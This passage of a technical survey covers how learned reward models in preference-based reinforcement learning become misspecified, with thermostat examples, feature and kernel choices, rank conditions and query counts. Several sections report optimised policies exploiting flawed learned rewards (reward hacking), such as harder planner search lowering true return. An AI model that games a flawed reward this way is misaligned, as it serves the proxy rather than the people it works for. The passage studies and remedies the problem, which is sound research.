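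The feeding task is much like the thermostat. Part of the true reward peaks when the spoon is at the mouth and falls with distance on either side. Most training trajectories approached from the front, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. Unlike a linear model, the network could have represented the peak, but so few trajectories went past the mouth that a steadily rising reward fitted almost as well. The study is therefore evidence that a highly accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy, but only indirect evidence about restricted model classes.

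The study then varied the conditions one at a time:

- Distractor features: removing inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint velocities, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which does matter.
- Model capacity: a larger network came closer to the true reward on the training data, with a distance of 0.210 against 0.233 for a smaller one. On the states that the optimised policy visited, it was farther away, at 0.707 against 0.598.
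- Noise: random errors in under 3% of the labels left test accuracy high while policy performance fell sharply. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.
- Partial observation: in a version of the feeding task where the learned reward otherwise led to 97% success, hiding the food from the reward model cut success to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without observing the food.

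More data helped some tasks more than others. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 pairs were enough to stop the learned reward from overrating the policy trained on it. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem, but adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved performance.

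These networks were small, and each result in the table comes from only three training runs, but later work has found the same pattern. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a planner that samples 256 action sequences at each step, scores them with a learned reward, and acts on a weighted average. Searching harder means putting more weight on the highest-scoring sequences. Across the paper's tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, while the learned reward's accuracy on new labels stayed between 75% and 97%. On a simulated running robot with crowd-sourced labels, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262. When the planner used the true reward instead, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980.

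In one of their experiments, a robot had to open a drawer. One of the two researchers labelled 300 pairs without knowing the true ranking, and agreed with it on 97.6% of the pairs where they expressed a preference. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but never with harder search. Training on 2,000 synthetic labels made harder search safe for the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task harder search still reduced the return from 977 to 319.

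*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a more obvious ambiguity. If every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one, a model that rewards red fits a preference for large boxes perfectly, but it chooses the wrong box when the colours are swapped. The paper's remedy is to ask people for a short reason with each choice and train the model to explain the choice through features related to that reason. It reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when such correlations change. Here too, the model could represent the correct reward, but the comparisons could not distinguish it from a wrong one.

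Real preference data can have similar gaps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that missing kinds of segment pairs had made the partial-return model fit poorly, and an experiment that added 50 pairs to each data set supported this.

### What theory usually assumes

Much of the theory of learning from human feedback assumes that the reward model is correctly specified. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and cites five earlier papers that do the same. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and calls it widely used. Bakshi and Bose also rely on it to calculate how many labels a planner needs before it can safely search.

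The assumption is convenient because better estimates of the weights then guarantee better policies. Zhou and colleagues show that the loss in return is at most twice the distance between the estimated and true weights. They present linear models as a benchmark for more general ones. But the thermostat has no true weights when x is the only feature, so the guarantee does not apply to its policy, even though the estimates can converge to 0.57.

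Some papers relax the assumption by adding an error term. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines ε_app as the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the true reward and its best linear approximation. Its bound on the loss from using a fitted reward includes an extra 2ε_app, which more data cannot reduce. The bound is useful if the features are nearly good enough, because ε_app is then small. For the thermostat, the best linear approximation is a constant ½, so 2ε_app is 1, which is the full range of returns, and the bound does not rule out any policy.

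The error term also doesn't account for which weights the fit converges to. Suppose the true rewards are 0.3, 0.2 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The best linear approximation has a slope of 0.35, which correctly selects x = 2, and a maximum error of 0.225, so 2ε_app is 0.45. Now suppose people only compare x = 0 with x = 1. These comparisons would determine the slope if the reward were linear, but here maximum likelihood converges to a slope of −0.1, which selects x = 0 and loses 0.7 in reward. A bound of 2ε_app can therefore hold only if something ensures that the fitted weights approach those of the best approximation, and fitting preferences by maximum likelihood does not ensure this.

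Nika and colleagues find that DPO can avoid the constant error if the designer reduces the penalty for departing from the starting policy as the data grow, which shrinks DPO's extra term. However, they assume that the available policies include the best policy under that penalty. Gopalan and colleagues drop this assumption and find the preference reversals described above. As a remedy, they add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss, which let the fit reach rewards outside the restricted set.

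### Testing for misspecification

The most direct test of a set of features is to collect preferences between trajectories with equal feature totals, such as two comfortable hours or a cold hour followed by a hot one. A linear model predicts an even split whatever its weights, so no weights can fit a systematic preference for one of the trajectories.

Twenty repetitions are usually enough to reveal the occupant's preference. If the linear model were correct, 15 or more of the 20 choices would favor the same side only about 4% of the time. With the occupant's true preferences, at least 15 would favor the comfortable hours about 97% of the time. Each pair should appear in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option isn't mistaken for a preference.

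A systematic preference shows that the model is wrong, but the features may not be the cause. For example, the occupant might dislike changes in temperature, which no sum of hourly rewards can represent. Comparisons of single hours can help to distinguish these cases. They give log-odds of 1 for comfortable against cold and 1 for comfortable against hot, which predict log-odds of 2 for the two-hour pair. If the data match this prediction, summing hourly rewards works and the features are the likely problem. An even split on one pair rules out a problem only for that pair, so the test needs enough pairs to cover the ways policies can differ without changing their features.

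If equal-feature pairs are hard to construct, the designer can fit the model separately to different subsets of the data. If the model is correct, the weights should agree up to sampling error, because the choice of pairs doesn't affect what they converge to. The thermostat model gives a weight of about 1 on comparisons with cold and −1 on comparisons with hot. With 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the standard errors are about 0.07, too small to explain the difference.

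Another option is to add a candidate feature and see whether the fit improves. In the 80/20 case, adding x² to a model fitted to 100 comparisons would raise twice the log-likelihood by about 14 on average, well above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. However, someone has to think of the right feature first.

Adding up the log-odds around cycles of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, tests whether any reward could fit the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, these sums must be zero. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers. Inconsistencies around cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit was small and no longer significant at the 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could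 also come from pooling different people and prompts. This test cannot replace a test of the features, because the thermostat's choices would pass it with log-odds that add up to zero.

The most relevant check in practice is to ask people about the behaviour that the optimised policy produces. In the 80/20 case, the model predicts that the occupant will choose a hot hour over a comfortable one 64% of the time, but the occupant does so only 27% of the time. Bakshi and Bose use 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals to estimate how far the learned reward can be trusted, then limit the search accordingly. On the drawer and plate tasks, this kept 86–94% of the return of the planner's starting policy. They warn that the check cannot detect a bias that the learned reward shares with the person ranking the pairs.

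## Which features make the optimal policy identifiable

Adding x² as a second feature lets the thermostat's model represent the occupant's rewards, which equal w₁x + w₂x² with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The teaching risk falls from 0.894 with x alone to 0.

Policies A and B still have the same mean temperature, but the mean of x² is 1 under A and ½·0 + ½·4 = 2 under B. Under the model, A's expected return is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 and B's is 2 − 2 = 0. The new feature lets the model account for the spread of the temperature, because the variance is the mean of x² minus the squared mean of x. The variance is 0 under A and 1 under B.

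The fitted weights also no longer depend on the mix of comparisons. The preference for comfortable over cold requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the preference for comfortable over hot requires −w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 satisfy both, so the fit converges to them whether 80% or 20% of the comparisons involve cold.

### Curve first, then add

The learner has to square each hour's temperature before adding up the hours. Squaring the total doesn't work:

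| Two hours | Sum of x | Square of the sum | Sum of x² | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

No function of the total temperature can separate these two trajectories, and that includes a neural network of any size.

The same issue arises with blood glucose. In their 2026 work on specifying rewards without running the environment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient whose true reward includes this penalty for a reading of b mg/dL:

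10 · [ 3.5506 · ( (ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]².

The penalty is zero at a glucose reading of about 139 and reaches about 25 at both 70 and 280. A patient whose readings alternate between 70 and 208 has a mean of 139 and an average penalty of about 17. A model that starts from total glucose cannot distinguish this patient from one who stays at 139 and has no penalty. One of their baselines takes this approach, summing the observations over a trajectory and then passing the totals to a neural network. They point out that it can rank trajectories but cannot serve as a reward function, because it assigns no value to a single step.

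### When someone knows the curve

The simplest solution is to use the correct curve as a feature. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki et al., 2021) uses a feature for keeping speed in a driving simulator that equals −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed. With temperature in place of speed, this is the comfort curve minus 1. Subtracting 1 doesn't affect the ranking of policies that run for the same number of hours, so this single feature with a weight of 1 ranks every thermostat policy correctly. Its teaching risk is still 1, the maximum, because the feature's vector, (−1, 0, −1), is perpendicular to the comfort curve's, (0, 1, 0). Adding a constant feature reduces the risk to 0 without changing the ranking of any policy.

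*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example, in which a firm decides how much to invest given its capital and current productivity. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, so there are 400 states. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: output, the capital left after depreciation, and the amount invested. Output is the only nonlinear feature. It equals productivity times the new capital stock raised to the power 0.55, so each further unit of capital adds less output.

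Here the learner observes demonstrations rather than preferences, in the form of policies from two experts who share a reward but act in environments with different dynamics. An expert's policy determines the reward only if the expert's long-run value of each state is also known, so two experts introduce 800 unknown values. Requiring both experts to imply the same reward gives a system of linear equations that needs rank 799 to determine the reward up to a constant, but its rank is 552. Adding more experts would not make the reward identifiable, because productivity evolves independently of the firm's actions, and Rolland and colleagues prove that an unrestricted reward is never identifiable from such data in that case.

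Restricting the reward to the three features adds three unknown weights, for a total of 803 unknowns. The enlarged system also has rank 803, so the reward is exactly identifiable, with no free constant. Preferences need different equations, but the benefit is similar because the learner has to determine only three weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action.

All of this takes the exponent 0.55 as given. If the designer has the wrong curve, the weights cannot correct it. Suppose the thermostat's only feature is −(x − 1.6)². Its values at the three readings are −2.56, −0.36 and −0.16, so any positive weight selects the hot room and any negative weight the cold one. Using x and x² as separate features avoids this, since

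−(x − m)² = −x² + 2mx − m²,

and the unknown peak m has become part of the weight on x. Exponents have no such finite expansion. A learner that doesn't know the firm's exponent must either fit a model that is nonlinear in its parameters or use a more flexible set of features.

### Indicators, polynomials and splines

A feature set with one indicator per reading can represent any reward, but it needs a weight for each reading and can't generalise between readings. If the sensor reports temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01, there are 201 weights, and learning that 1.00 is comfortable gives no information about 1.01.

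With polynomial features, comparisons at some readings also inform the reward estimates at others. Powers of x up to n − 1, including the constant, can reproduce any reward on n distinct readings, so 1, x and x² are enough for three. Polynomials work best when low powers describe the reward well. A penalty that starts abruptly at one temperature may require many powers, and high powers can swing widely outside the range that people have compared.

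Splines divide the range into pieces instead. The simplest version adds features of the form max(x − c, 0), which are zero up to a knot c and rise steadily after it. With a knot at 1, the reward

x − 2·max(x − 1, 0)

rises to 1 and falls back to 0, as required. Where the knots go matters, though. With a knot at 1.5, the weights 1 and −4 also fit all three readings exactly, but the curve peaks at 1.5. If someone then installs a heater that can hold any temperature, and comfort is really 2x − x², the fitted reward selects x = 1.5, for a true reward of 0.75 instead of 1. Placing knots every 0.1 allows an approximation within 0.0025 of the true curve everywhere. A policy that is best for that approximation loses at most 0.0025 an hour.

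These methods work well for one or two variables and badly for hundreds. The pandemic simulator that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use has 312 observed variables, which give 48,828 squares and pairwise products, before any higher powers. Giving each variable its own curve and adding the curves keeps the number of features manageable (ten per variable would make 3,120), but this assumes that the variables don't interact. A sum of curves could not represent an occupant who tolerates heat only when the air is dry.

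### Kernels

Kernel methods use a very large, often infinite, set of features without listing them. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two observations and equals the dot product of their feature vectors. The fitted reward is a weighted sum of similarities to observations in the data.

The kernel k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)², for example, expands to 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², the dot product for the features 1, √2·x and x². We can check that it separates the two-hour trajectories (1, 1) and (0, 2) without computing any features. The squared length of the difference between their feature totals is

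k(0,0) + k(2,2) + 2k(0,2) + 4k(1,1) − 4k(0,1) − 4k(1,2) = 1 + 25 + 2 + 16 − 4 − 36 = 4.

The same sum for the plain kernel xx′ is 0, so that kernel gives the same tie as before. Both calculations compare single hours and then add the results. A kernel on total temperature would square the sum, which is the earlier mistake.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove that a learner can reach near-optimal policies this way from preferences alone. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

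- It fits a reward to all past choices by logistic regression on differences of summed kernel features, with a penalty that keeps the function from becoming too complex.
- It adds random noise to this reward, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have explored little. The noise comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose covariance is given by a kernel.
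- It estimates the value of future states from the observed transitions, with a bonus for uncertainty.
- It runs two policies, each greedy for its own noisy estimate, and asks which trajectory the person prefers.

Regret is the shortfall in expected return compared with the optimal policy, averaged here over the two policies in each round. After K rounds, the bound on regret per round shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

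K^( −(β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)) ), where β = 1 + 2ν/d.

Here ν measures the smoothness of the functions that the kernel allows, and d is the number of state and action variables. The exponent is always negative, so the bound goes to zero as comparisons are added, but it can do so extremely slowly. With ν = 2.5, halving the bound takes about 33 times as many comparisons for two variables and about a billion times as many for ten. The bound also contains a factor that grows roughly as e^H for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, which is about 26 billion for a day of 24 hourly steps. Because these figures describe a guarantee, actual learning may be much faster. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

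Their theorem requires both the reward and the transition probabilities to belong to the function space of a known kernel. They study Matérn kernels, whose function spaces contain only continuous functions. A second glucose reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use has a fixed penalty for readings below 70, so it is discontinuous and lies outside all of these spaces. A kernel also works only on the inputs it is given. Katz and colleagues note that earlier work modelled rewards as Gaussian processes but still used hand-designed features.

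### Learning a feature from preferences

A neural network can learn a nonlinear feature. For a driving task, Katz and colleagues added one learned feature to four hand-coded features that covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. At each step, a network with 100 hidden units computed the new feature from the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance to another car. The reward was a weighted sum of all five features, and training adjusted the network and the weights together to predict people's choices.

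Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, which the program chose using the hand-coded features alone. Seventy of the answers were used to train the network, and the other 30 to select the best 5 of 40 training runs. On a standard set of 75 further pairs, the learned feature raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except the one whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best.

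The learned curves were plausible. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, whereas the hand-coded heading feature fell off much more gently. The best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all drivers under the hand-coded features alone, but differed under the five features. However, the network had about 600 parameters and learned from only 70 answers, so the answers could not have determined the feature uniquely. The study mainly measured prediction accuracy, which can be high even when the resulting policy is poor, and assessed the trajectories only by inspection.

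Learned features are also limited by the network's inputs. The network received the distance between the cars but not which one was ahead, so its feature could not distinguish being in front from being behind. After Katz and colleagues added an input that combined relative position and speed, one driver's feature showed a preference for being in front.

A network can also correct a hand-written reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction g and add it to the reward at each transition. Suppose the thermostat's designer believes warmer is always better and writes r = x. The correction needs to be −2 for a hot hour and 0 elsewhere, which is simpler than the whole comfort curve.

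Their method compares trajectories from the current best policy with trajectories from a reference policy, then fits g with two extra penalties. One discourages corrections on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other discourages changes to the preferred trajectory in wrongly ranked pairs, so the fit lowers the reward of the rejected one. For example, if the occupant prefers a comfortable hour but the original reward ranks a hot one higher, the correction mostly lowers the hot hour's reward. Both penalties fade over time in case the original reward was wrong in other ways. On benchmarks where hand-written rewards lead to bad policies, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning from scratch. Its theoretical guarantee covers only finite problems in which the true return is a weighted sum of known trajectory features, so it does not show when the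 neural version will find the right curve.

### Choosing features by teaching risk

Sometimes features must be chosen from a list, such as sensors that a robot could carry. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy method for a teacher who knows the true reward and the learner's current features. In each round, the teacher adds the feature from the list that most reduces the teaching risk, and the learner then trains a policy to match the teacher's feature expectations.

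Suppose the thermostat starts with only a constant feature, and its teacher can add x, x² or an indicator for hot.

| Features | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| constant | 0.816 |
| constant, x | 0.816 |
| constant, x² | 0.784 |
| constant, hot indicator | 0.707 |
| constant and any two of the others | 0 |

The teacher would add the hot indicator first and could then complete the set with either of the other two features. The table also shows a weakness of choosing one feature at a time. Adding x alone does not reduce the risk, even though x and x² together eliminate it.

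Haug and colleagues tested the greedy method on 20-by-20 grids, with a new set of 70 randomly selected features available in each experiment. Across 100 experiments, it did significantly better than adding features at random, but slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate and picked the feature that led to the best policy. The simulation method was very slow and required the teacher to know how the learner learns. On smaller grids with a few very good and very bad cells, the greedy method usually began with a feature for one of those cells.

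In preference learning, nobody can compute the teaching risk directly, because the true reward is unknown. But a designer can measure the part of the reward that the features miss from choices between trajectories with equal feature totals. The log-odds between two such trajectories equal the true reward of each state times the difference in visits to it, summed over states. For the thermostat, (1, 1) against (0, 2) has log-odds of 2 and a visit difference of (−1, 2, −1). Dividing the log-odds by the length of that difference, √6, gives about 0.816, the teaching risk for the features 1 and x. With more states, the designer would need several such pairs, and could then add whichever candidate feature best accounts for the measured log-odds. Haug and colleagues did not study preferences, and they left nonlinear settings to future work.

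### Features from language models

EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), a 2026 method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, uses language models to propose the features from a short description of the task and the available observations. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They list possible objectives, drop those that the observations cannot measure, and write the rest as Python functions of a single transition. Any nonlinearity is therefore correctly applied before the feature values are summed over an episode. The models also guess a range for each feature's total over an episode.

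In the second stage, EARS draws imagined trajectories without running the environment. Each trajectory is just a list of feature totals from the guessed ranges. EARS picks pairs that differ in at most two features and for which predictions vary most among the reward models that fit the answers so far. After collecting preferences, it fits one weight per feature.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored the results by the rank correlation between the learned and true returns of 500 real trajectories. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For the scores in the table, another language model chose between the imagined trajectories using a detailed description of the true reward.

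| Domain | What the true reward contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, first reward | critical cases, lockdown level to the power 1.5, changes of level, tightening when infections are low | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, second reward | the same without the last term | 0.71 |
| Glucose, first reward | the curved glucose penalty, insulin use, death | 0.84 |
| Glucose, second reward | insulin cost, a fixed penalty below 70, death | 0.95 |
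| Traffic, first reward | closeness to a target speed, safe distances, gentle acceleration | 0.20 |
| Traffic, second reward | mean speed | 0.97 |

Asking a language model to write the whole reward from the same description gave 0.21 on the first glucose reward and 1.00 on the second traffic reward. So EARS helped most with the curved penalty and not at all with mean speed, which needs no curve. With 2,000 noisy preferences simulated from the true reward, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic, 0.74 and 0.71 for glucose, and 0.90 for the second traffic reward. Replacing the designed features with the raw observations cut the glucose scores to 0.44 and 0.07. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant variables in the raw observations. The missing curve probably contributed to the drop on the first glucose reward, since no weighted sum of raw readings can peak at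 139.

The results from simulated preferences warrant some caution. The true reward applies to real transitions, so labelling imagined trajectories required a function that maps feature totals to returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted this function to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which may make those results look better than they are. They also did not train policies on the learned rewards, because that would have taken too much computation. A high rank correlation does not guarantee that a learned reward has the right optimum.

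A more serious problem with imagined trajectories is that they cannot reveal a missing feature. If x is the only feature, two comfortable hours and a cold hour followed by a hot one both appear as "total temperature 2", so the person cannot express a preference between them. Any nonlinear function of x that the language models omit in the first stage therefore remains missing.

Imagined trajectories can also be impossible. If the features are temperature x and its square x², EARS draws their totals independently. For a 24-hour day, it could combine a total of 48 for x with a total of 0 for x². The first total requires a hot room all day and the second a cold one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can judge such cases sensibly.

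### Features from a causal graph

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) offer a more systematic way to choose the terms of a reward. The designer first lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For instance, asking why "avoid traffic" matters leads to "minimise time", which trip duration can measure. This typically yields more variables than the reward needs, and many of them are causes or effects of one another.

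The designer then draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and assigns each variable a penalty for selecting it. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The task is to cover every important variable with the lowest total penalty. Shi and Knox prove that this is the same as finding the lowest-penalty set of variables that blocks every path from the graph's starting points to the important variables, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

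In the thermostat example, this step can cause the misspecification that features are meant to solve. Suppose the important variable is the occupant's satisfaction, which depends only on temperature. Surveying satisfaction costs 5 and measuring temperature costs 1, so the cheapest cover is temperature alone. The true reward is linear in satisfaction but not in temperature, so the substitution turns a realizable reward into a misspecified one. Covering a variable makes the information about it available, but a weighted sum may not be able to use that information. The designer would have to add the curve relating temperature to satisfaction as a separate step.

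Shi and Knox set the weights by treating each answer as a constraint. They construct each hypothetical pair of outcome lists to cut the region of remaining weight vectors near its centre, so that each preference rules out about half of them. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms. However, the method assumes every answer is correct, so a single mistake can permanently exclude the true weights. The hypothetical pairs also contain only the selected variables, so, like imagined trajectories, they don't reveal a missing nonlinearity. Shi and Knox present the framework without experiments.

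Some of the suggested variables are not sums over steps. For example, peak acceleration, the proxy for collisions, is a maximum over the whole trip. A per-step reward can include it only if the state records the highest acceleration so far.

### Whether linear rewards are enough

Shi and Knox defend their linear form by citing Ng and Russell for the argument that linear rewards are necessary for feasible computation and generally sufficient, because the basis functions can capture any nonlinearity. It is true that some basis can represent any reward, but almost trivially so, since the true reward can always be the only feature, with a weight of 1. Haug and colleagues rule this out in their teaching problem because it amounts to telling the learner the answer.

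The general argument does not show whether a particular basis contains the right curve, which is what a designer needs to know. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the linear form for large state spaces as an approximation in its abstract. Linearity still has advantages, including a fitting problem with no false optima and weights that people can read. But it moves the difficulty from fitting the reward to choosing the basis, and collecting more preferences of the usual kind will not fix a bad choice.

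The same reasoning applies to language models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed internal features, as in *Active Preference Optimization*. Suppose readers prefer answers of medium length, and the features of a medium answer lie exactly halfway between those of a short and a long one. Its score is then always the average of the other two, so no weights can place it above both. With thousands of features, any three answers are unlikely to line up this exactly. But the same weights must apply to every prompt, and when there are more answers than features, no choice of weights can produce certain patterns of reward. Training the earlier layers as well can let the model represent a nonlinear reward that the fixed features could not, but the fitting problem may then have many local optima.

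## Which comparisons must be observed

A model with the right features can still lead to the wrong policy if people never compare the right trajectories. Suppose the thermostat's features are x and x², so its model can represent the true reward, but the occupant only compares cold hours with comfortable ones. Even unlimited choices would establish only that w₁ + w₂ = 1, because the log-odds of preferring a comfortable hour are 1. The true weights (2, −1) satisfy this equation, but so do the weights (1, 0), which give the cold, comfortable and hot rooms rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and therefore select the hot room.

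All weights on this line fit the choices equally well, so the result depends on the fitting algorithm. Gradient descent from zero weights moves only along the feature difference (1, 1) and ends at (½, ½). The rewards are then 0, 1 and 3, so the policy again makes the room hot. Comparisons of comfortable with hot add a second equation, −w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and only (2, −1) satisfies both equations.

### The rank condition

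For a model with p features, let each compared pair contribute one row to a matrix X, where the row is the difference between the feature totals of the two trajectories. Unlimited repetitions give the log-odds of every pair, which we can collect in a vector ℓ. If the model is correct, the weights satisfy

X w = ℓ.

This equation has exactly one solution if and only if X has rank p, meaning that p of the compared differences are linearly independent. For the thermostat, comparing comfortable with cold gives the row (1, 1) and comparing comfortable with hot gives (−1, −3), so the rank is 2. Trajectories made up only of cold and comfortable hours always differ by a multiple of (1, 1), so comparisons between them cannot raise the rank above 1, however many are observed.

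Some policies can be compared even when the rank of X is too low to determine the weights w. Adding a vector v with X v = 0 to w doesn't change the fit. The difference in return between two policies is w·(μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)), so the data determine it if μ(π₁) − μ(π₂) is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Otherwise, a suitable v can give the difference any value. Comparisons therefore rank all policies correctly if and only if the rows of X span every difference in feature expectations that policies can produce.

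If the thermostat has only policies A and B, which differ only in the mean of x², their difference in mean features is (0, −1), and one well-chosen pair is enough to identify the better policy. Two comfortable hours differ from a cold hour followed by a hot one by (0, −2), so log-odds of 2 in favor of the comfortable hours give w₂ = −1. This comparison gives no information about w₁, but A's advantage over B is −w₂ = 1 whatever w₁ is.

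Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the rank condition in terms of trajectories. They take p + 1 trajectories and form a matrix in which each row contains one trajectory's p feature totals followed by a 1. If this matrix has rank p + 1 and the data contain the exact Bradley–Terry probability for every pair, minimising the cross-entropy loss recovers the true reward. Cold, comfortable and hot hours give the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 4, 1), which have rank 3, so these three trajectories suffice for two features.

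The result requires a number for how strongly a person prefers one trajectory over another, which a single choice does not provide. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating it from ratings of the two trajectories. They warn that practitioners generally don't know whether the reward is linear in the features, or how to choose trajectories that meet the condition. They therefore expect that real data sets will need significantly more than p + 1 comparisons.

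### When only the best policy matters

Finding the best policy requires only that every reward that fits the data leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward. With exact log-odds and unrestricted weights, this usually takes the same comparisons as ranking all policies. Suppose there is one best policy π*, and its feature expectations differ from those of some other policy by a vector outside the row span of X. Then some v with X v = 0 changes the gap between the two, and adding a large enough multiple of v to the weights puts the other policy ahead. The comparisons must therefore span every difference between π* and its alternatives. Subtracting these differences from each other gives the difference between any two policies, so the condition is the same as for ranking all policies.

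Limiting the possible weights makes the best policy easier to identify. If the designer knows that a hot hour is no better than a cold one, comparing cold with comfortable is enough to select x = 1, even though w₁ and w₂ remain unknown. It also helps to know that the occupant never errs. The designer can then identify the best reading from two answers, if the occupant prefers comfortable to cold and comfortable to hot, but can't tell how much better it is or how cold compares with hot.

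In both cases, the learner needs only an upper bound on the reward of each alternative, but it needs that bound even for states the optimal policy never visits. For example, a learner with the weights (1, 0) would choose the hot room, even though these weights give the correct rewards to cold and comfortable hours and the optimal policy visits only comfortable hours.

### How many queries it takes

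In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study the more demanding problem of finding a compatible reward, one that reproduces people's preferences between all pairs of trajectories. Such a reward is accurate everywhere, so it can be reused in other environments, but finding it generally takes more queries than finding a good policy.

Each trajectory has H steps, with n possible state-action pairs at each step, and the reward can differ from step to step. A vector of Hn zeros and ones represents the trajectory, with a one for the state-action pair that occurs at each step. Subtracting one trajectory's vector from another's gives the query vector, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. For a one-hour thermostat with three possible readings, where cold is the first entry and comfortable is the second, comparing comfortable with cold gives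 (−1, 1, 0). The query vector is the feature difference from the rank condition, with one indicator feature for each state-action pair at each step.

A set of queries is sufficient if the rewards that fit its answers are exactly the compatible ones. A basis is a sufficient set with as few queries as possible. Drago and colleagues prove lower bounds on its size in the worst case, which depend on what the answers reveal:

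| Answers | Minimum number of queries | Example: n = 100, H = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact choice probabilities | H(n − 1) | 2,376 |
| Noiseless choices, each query chosen after the previous answer | of the order of H·n·log₂ n | about 12,600 |
| Noiseless choices, all queries chosen in advance | H·n(n − 1)/2 | 118,800 |

If the probabilities are known exactly, n − 1 queries per step determine all reward differences within that step. One constant per step remains undetermined, but it doesn't affect any choice because every trajectory has the same length. The one-hour thermostat needs two queries.

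Without noise, the learner must at least rank the n state-action pairs at each step. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in that ranking is better. A learner that has to choose all its queries in advance doesn't know which state-action pairs will be neighbours, so it must compare each one with every other. A learner that sees each answer before choosing the next query can use a sorting algorithm. Sorting 100 items takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, which gives the 12,600 in the table for 24 steps.

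These numbers can still be too low for noiseless choices over several steps, because they only account for the order within each step. In the broken thermostat example, ranking single hours does not determine whether two cold hours are better than a comfortable hour and a hot one.

These counts assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards at its steps. If the value can be any function of the whole trajectory, one trajectory's value gives no information about another's, and Drago and colleagues point out that each trajectory must then appear in at least one query. A day of 24 hourly readings, each cold, comfortable or hot, has 3²⁴ ≈ 282 billion possible trajectories. With a sum of hourly rewards and exact probabilities, 48 queries are enough. The log-odds argument for rewards of any shape also holds when the value is an arbitrary function of the trajectory, but it then requires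 more comparisons than anyone could collect.

### Leaving out one query

Omitting one necessary query can cause a large error. Suppose hourly rewards lie between 0 and 1, and noiseless choices show that comfortable and hot are both better than cold. If nobody compares comfortable with hot, the rewards (0, 0.99, 0.01) and (0, 0.01, 0.99) for cold, comfortable and hot are both consistent with the choices. A learner that chooses the second when the first is true will keep the room hot and lose 0.98 in reward every hour.

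Drago and colleagues prove a general version for noiseless choices. Removing any query from a minimal sufficient set can, in some environment, produce an error that does not shrink as the other queries accumulate. They measure this error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a reward in one set to the nearest reward in the other. They give its size as R_max, the maximum reward, but the correct bound is R_max/2. Their proof finds two rewards about R_max apart, which overstates the distance to the nearest correct reward. A nearly constant reward with the right order and values near R_max/2 is never much more than R_max/2 away from any reward between 0 and R_max.

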